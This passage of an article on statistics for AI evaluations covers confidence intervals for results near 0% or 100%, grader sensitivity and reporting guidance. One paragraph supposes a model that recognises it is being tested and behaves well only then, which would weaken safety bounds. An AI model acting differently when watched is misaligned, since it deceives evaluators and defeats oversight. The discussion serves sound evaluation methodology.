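Later results show how much counts out of ten can vary. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports 2 completions in 10 attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while AISI's later post reports 3 in 10. In that post, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10. Newcombe's interval for the improvement from 3 to 6 is −11.8 to 60.1 percentage points. It includes zero, so ten attempts each are too few to confirm an improvement even when the observed rate doubles.

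A much larger difference can be clear from a few runs. On AISI's harder network, Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* does not give the number of attempts for Sol. If Sol had 12 attempts, Newcombe's interval for the difference would be 65.7 to 100 points, and if it had five, the interval would be 50.2 to 100. The Wald and bootstrap intervals would both run from 100 to 100 points, with zero width, however few attempts Sol had.

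## Choosing an interval and writing the report

The right interval depends on what the evaluator wants to claim, the possible outcomes of a single trial, and how many of the trials are independent. An evaluator who settles these points before testing can calculate how many trials the claim needs, and is less able to choose a method because it gives a favorable result.

### A procedure in four steps

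1. Write the claim as a sentence about a rate, and name the unit it generalises over. The claim may be about more runs of the same prompts, new prompts from the same pool, or new kinds of task.
2. Check whether every trial ends in one of two outcomes. A harmful act either happens or does not, but a score for the share of steps completed can take many values.
3. Count the independent units. If an evaluator runs each of 60 prompts five times and wants to make a claim about new prompts, there are only 60 independent units.
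4. Choose the method from this table.

| Claim and data | Method |
|---|---|
| A single rate, from independent yes-or-no trials | Wilson interval |
| "The rate is below x", from the same kind of trials | Exact one-sided upper bound |
| Either of these claims about new prompts, with several runs per prompt | The same method with an effective sample size |
| A difference between two models' rates | Newcombe for separate trials, Bonett–Price for shared prompts |
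| An average of graded scores, an F1 score or a time horizon | Bootstrap over the units, if the outcomes vary |

The first step can change the result far more than the choice of formula. Suppose 300 runs contain no harmful act. If they came from 300 prompts, the exact upper bound is 0.99%. If they came from 60 prompts with five runs each, the bound on the average rate for those 60 prompts is still 0.99%, but the bound for new prompts is 4.9%. Assuming an intraclass correlation of 0.3 lowers the bound for new prompts to 2.2%. Switching from the Wilson interval to the Clopper–Pearson interval for 0/300 only changes the upper limit from 1.26% to 1.22%.

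The US standards agency NIST draws a similar distinction in AI 800-3, its publication on statistical models for benchmark results. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, NIST separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy over similar questions and says the two need different calculations.

The Wilson formula works for a single rate at any count, so a table can use it throughout even when some results are zero and others are not. Clopper–Pearson is the alternative when someone needs guaranteed coverage. Arawjo's evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would give no interval for the 12 successful runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy network. This cutoff is too strict for a single yes-or-no rate, because Clopper–Pearson's guarantee holds for any number of independent trials.

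A claim that a behaviour is rare needs the exact one-sided bound because the one-sided Wilson bound is too low when there are no events. With repeated runs, either method needs an effective sample size, which depends on the correlation the evaluator assumes when no events are observed. The bootstrap is for statistics the other methods don't cover, such as F1 and averages of graded scores.

Generalised linear mixed models (GLMMs), which estimate the effects of language models and questions together, are another option for complicated data. NIST illustrates them with 22 language models on three benchmarks, and finds that they often quantify uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But they don't solve the problem at 0%. GLMMs use log-odds, which are minus infinity for a 0% rate, so an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit has no finite estimate for a language model with no successes. The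 evaluator would have to add a prior, and the upper limit would then depend on it.

### Switching to Wilson only at 0% and 100%

A common fix for bootstrap software is to use the Wilson interval when every outcome is the same and the bootstrap otherwise. With 100 trials and a true rate of 1%, this raises the percentile bootstrap's coverage from 63.3% to 99.9%, because samples without events now get an interval that contains the true rate.

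But it can also make the upper limit fall when an event occurs, as in the earlier example with 20 trials. The table shows upper limits for 0, 1 and 2 events in 100 trials. In the last three columns, the evaluator uses the Wilson interval for the first row and a bootstrap for the others.

| Events | Wilson throughout | Percentile | BCa, ties not counted | BCa, ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
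| 0 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 5.4% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5% or 6% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 7.0% |

If a report uses the Wilson interval for models with no harmful acts and the percentile bootstrap for the rest, a model with one harmful act can get a lower upper limit than a model with none. In 100 trials, the limits are 3.0% for one act and 3.7% for none, so a reader who compares them will conclude that the model with one act is safer. The same reversal happens in any evaluation with at least 14 trials, because in n trials the bootstrap limit for one act is 3/n and the Wilson limit for none is close to 3.84/n.

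The effect on coverage is also serious. If the true rate is 3.5%, 10.3% of 100-trial evaluations will have exactly one event. Their upper limit will be 3%, which is below the true rate, whereas a two-sided 95% interval should miss on that side only 2.5% of the time. The Wilson interval for one event extends to 5.4% and contains the true rate.

BCa has the same fault if the software ignores ties, but not if it counts each tie as half. With ties counted as half, the limit for one event is 5% or 6%, depending on the random draws. SciPy versions differ in how they handle ties, so an evaluator who applies this repair could see the fault in one version and not in another.

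The fault can also depend on which outcome the evaluator counts. If the evaluator counts successes, BCa without ties gives a lower limit of about 93% for 99 successes in 100 trials. This is below the 96.3% that Wilson gives for 100 out of 100, so the failure lowers the limit on the success rate, as it should. The reversal returns if the evaluator counts the single failure as the event instead.

Using one method for every rate avoids these problems. The upper Wilson and Clopper–Pearson limits both rise with each additional event. The evaluator doesn't need a special rule for zero, and readers can compare any two rows.

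Choosing an interval is harder for graded scores because no single formula suits them all. With 20 scores of zero, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the average is 16.8%. If one of the 20 scores is 1 and the rest are zero, the percentile bootstrap gives an upper limit of 15%, so the limit falls even though the average rises. The evaluator can prevent this by never reporting an upper limit below the one for an all-zero sample of the same size. This rule can't reduce coverage because it only ever raises the upper limit.

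### Published practice

Many published results have no interval. Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics, and NIST also notes that some presentations of benchmark results omit error bars. Evaluation tools are part of the reason. Two industry products, Weights & Biases Weave and promptfoo, offered no measure of uncertainty when Arawjo wrote, and Arawjo's earlier tool, ChainForge, plots bars without error bars. LLM Comparator displays 95% intervals but does not describe how it calculates them.

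*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of matching the interval method to the outcome. It examines whether robot-control models that complete a task also do it safely, without striking furniture or tipping the object they carry. It uses Wilson intervals for the three rates it reports: success, safety, and success with a safety violation. It also scores the worst violation in each attempt from 0 to 1 and uses a bootstrap with 10,000 resamples for the average of these scores.

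The number of tasks still matters if the interval is meant to apply to new tasks. Each result in their tabletop tests comes from 20 attempts at each of ten tasks. If a model succeeded in all 200 attempts, the Wilson interval would be 98.1% to 100%, which is reasonable for those ten tasks. For new tasks, the lower limit would be 94.7% with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, and 72.2% if all the attempts at a task had the same outcome.

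Their bootstrap interval would also have zero width for a model with no violations, because every severity score would be zero. This does not affect their main tabletop results, because the 15 models with average success above 90% violated a safety rule in 18% to 28% of attempts. For a model with no violations in 200 attempts, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit of 1.8% on the violation rate would also bound the average severity.

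Publishing the counts is more important than publishing any particular interval, because readers can use the counts to calculate whichever interval they prefer. They can calculate one from GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs, but not from "every completed run", which omits the number of runs.

### Official guidance

NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, on January 30, 2026. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. One of the draft's three sections covers analysing and reporting results. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalising too far.

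That wording is inadequate for success rates of 0% and 100%, because an evaluator could report "0% (standard error 0)" and appear to have followed the recommendation.

Other parts of the draft are more useful for results of 0% or 100%. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST distinguishes the variation due to sampling a model's answers from the variation due to sampling test items, and advises evaluators to consider publishing results for each item as well as totals. With the results for each item, a reader can see whether 300 clean runs came from 300 prompts or 60.

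The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further. They recommend reporting how outcomes vary between runs of the same task, and in their own tests they run every task five times. They also recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, because people may prefer a system with frequent harmless failures to one whose rare failures are disastrous. An upper bound of 1% on a rate does not indicate how severe the events are unless the evaluator defines the event narrowly, for example as deleting a production database.

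International guidance mostly leaves out the tests that produce claims of "never observed". In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises third-party evaluators on choosing and running tests. The document mainly concerns capabilities and does not cover tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, adversarial tests of safeguards, or the interpretation of results.

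On July 8, 2026, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a member of the network, published *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which says that evaluators should provide enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. UK AISI calls the piece "a case for maximum transparency". For a 0% result, following this advice would mean publishing at least the counts, the number of separate prompts and the method behind any interval.

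According to Arawjo, the proposed Canadian and NIST guidelines ask for confidence intervals and for steps to reduce errors by automated graders. Arawjo criticises such calls for making no recommendations for small samples, which leaves evaluators to choose the method themselves. This problem is most serious at 0% and 100%, where the most familiar methods fail completely.

### Events that the grader misses

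All the intervals so far assume that the evaluator recognises every event. Many evaluations use a language model as the grader, and a grader that overlooks harmful answers makes the observed rate too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with an older formula from disease screening:

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

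Sensitivity is the share of real events that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of non-events that it leaves unflagged. If the grader never flags a non-event, specificity is 1 and the formula reduces to the flagged rate divided by the sensitivity.

The same division corrects an upper bound. With a sensitivity of 80%, the flagged rate is 80% of the true rate, so a bound of 0.99% on the flagged rate becomes a bound of 1.24% on the true rate. The division remains valid even if the grader raises false alarms, because they can only increase the flagged rate and so can't make a result with no flags more likely.

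| Grader's sensitivity | 95% upper bound for 0/300 | Trials without a flag needed to claim a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99% | 299 |
| 90% | 1.10% | 332 |
| 80% | 1.24% | 373 |
| 50% | 1.99% | 598 |

In practice the sensitivity is uncertain as well. The evaluator has to estimate it by giving the grader a calibration set of answers that people have already labelled. If the grader catches all 20 known harmful answers, its observed sensitivity is 100%, which is another result at the ceiling and needs its own bound. The evaluator can divide the 5% chance of error equally between the two bounds:

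- the upper bound on the flagged rate, with a 2.5% chance of error, is 1.22%
- the lower bound on the sensitivity, with a 2.5% chance of error, is 83.2%
- the upper bound on the true rate is 1.22% / 83.2%, or 1.47%.

If the grader catches only 16 of the 20, the lower bound on its sensitivity is 56.3% and the upper bound on the true rate is 2.2%.

Lee and colleagues give a more general interval that combines the uncertainty in the test set and the calibration set. It adds artificial outcomes to both, much as the Agresti–Coull interval does, so it has some width even when the grader flags nothing. If the grader flags none of 300 answers and correctly labels a calibration set of 20 harmful and 100 harmless answers, the two-sided interval is 0% to 1.8%. With only 20 harmless answers in the calibration set, the upper limit rises to 4.1%, because the formula allows for more uncertainty about false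 alarms. That uncertainty is irrelevant to an upper limit when there are no flags, so direct division is better in that case. Their interval is more useful when the grader flags some answers and a few of the flags may be wrong.

Finding enough harmful answers for calibration is hard. The International Network recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, but for a rare behaviour, such a sample mainly measures false alarms. If 0.5% of answers are harmful, 200 randomly chosen answers will contain one harmful answer on average, far too few to estimate sensitivity. The evaluator needs a separate collection of known harmful answers, perhaps taken from an earlier model or written by people for the purpose.

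A grader may be worse at judging the new model than at judging the model that supplied the calibration examples. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one no better than chance. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions, its scores were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using a shared calibration for two models made the more accurate one look clearly worse.

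Fiedler recommends measuring the grader separately on each model and reporting the difference. Separate measurement is often impossible after a clean result, because the new model has produced no known harmful answers. It is then sensible to report the bound for a lower sensitivity as well as for the estimated one. People could also read some of the unflagged answers, but finding nothing harmful in 50 of them would still leave an upper bound of 5.8% on the share of unflagged answers that are harmful.

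### Prompts, test conditions and stopping rules

A bound applies only to the kind of prompt in the test. Suppose an evaluator finds no events in 300 prompts, which gives an upper bound of 0.99%, but 1% of real use is of a kind that the prompts don't represent. In the worst case, the model always misbehaves on that 1%, so the upper bound on its overall rate is 99% of 0.99% plus 1%, or about 2.0%. More trials with the same kind of prompt can't bring the overall bound below 1%.

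Small changes in wording may be enough to make a prompt unrepresentative. Princeton University researchers found that agents often cope well with real technical failures but can fail when someone rewords a request. Testing several rewordings helps, as long as the evaluator treats rewordings of the same request as a cluster.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it recognised half of the 300 trials and behaved well only for that reason, the other 150 would be the only evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use, and the bound would rise from 0.99% to 2.0%. If it recognised all of them, the result would give no bound for ordinary use. The evaluator can't tell from the count of events how many trials the model recognised, and so needs other evidence, such as the model's written reasoning or a comparison with more realistic conditions.

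Evaluators should fix the number of trials and the stopping rule before the first trial. Stopping at the first event does no harm if the evaluator then drops the claim being tested, but starting over gives the model another chance to pass by luck. A model with a true event rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 trials without an event. If the evaluator finds a reason to change the test after each failure and starts again, the model's chance of passing at least once rises to 9.6% in two attempts and 22% in five.

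Early runs often reveal faults in a test's code or instructions, which can be good reasons to change it. The International Network advises evaluators to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. If the report will claim that an outcome is rare, it is safest to finish these changes before running the planned number of new trials.

Excluded runs can matter as much as repeated ones. The Wilson interval for GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 runs starts at 74.1%. This leaves out a twelfth run, which an infrastructure problem cut short. If that run had ended in failure, the interval would have started at 64.6%. Leaving out the run is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with the model's behaviour, but a report should mention the exclusion.

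### Wording a result of 0 in 300

A poor report sentence would be:

> The model never gives harmful answers (0% ± 0%) and is safe to deploy.

The word "never" presents an observed rate as the true rate. The error bar comes from a formula that fails at 0%, and the sentence omits the number of trials. The conclusion about deployment also needs evidence about other harms and other conditions.

Suppose instead that the evaluator planned 300 trials, chose the prompts at random from a defined pool and tested the grader on 20 known harmful answers. A sound sentence would be:

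> The grader flagged no harmful answers to 300 prompts chosen at random from the pool and run once each (0/300). It caught 20 of 20 known harmful answers but could still miss some. Allowing for this, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful answers to prompts from this pool is 1.5%.

The evaluator should round an upper bound up, not to the nearest figure. Rounding the bound of 1.004% for 297 clean trials down to 1%, for example, might lead a reader to think the rate is below 1%.

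A reviewer of such a report should look for:

- the number of events, trials and separate prompts, and the number of runs per prompt
- the name of the interval method, its confidence level, and whether it is one-sided or two-sided
- where the prompts came from, and whether the claim extends beyond them
- the assumed correlation between runs of the same prompt, with the limit for at least one stronger correlation
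- how many known events the grader caught, and which model produced them
- any evidence that the model recognised the test
- when the evaluator chose the number of trials and the stopping rule, and which runs they repeated or left out
- error bars that are missing or have zero width, and upper limits that fall when the number of events rises.
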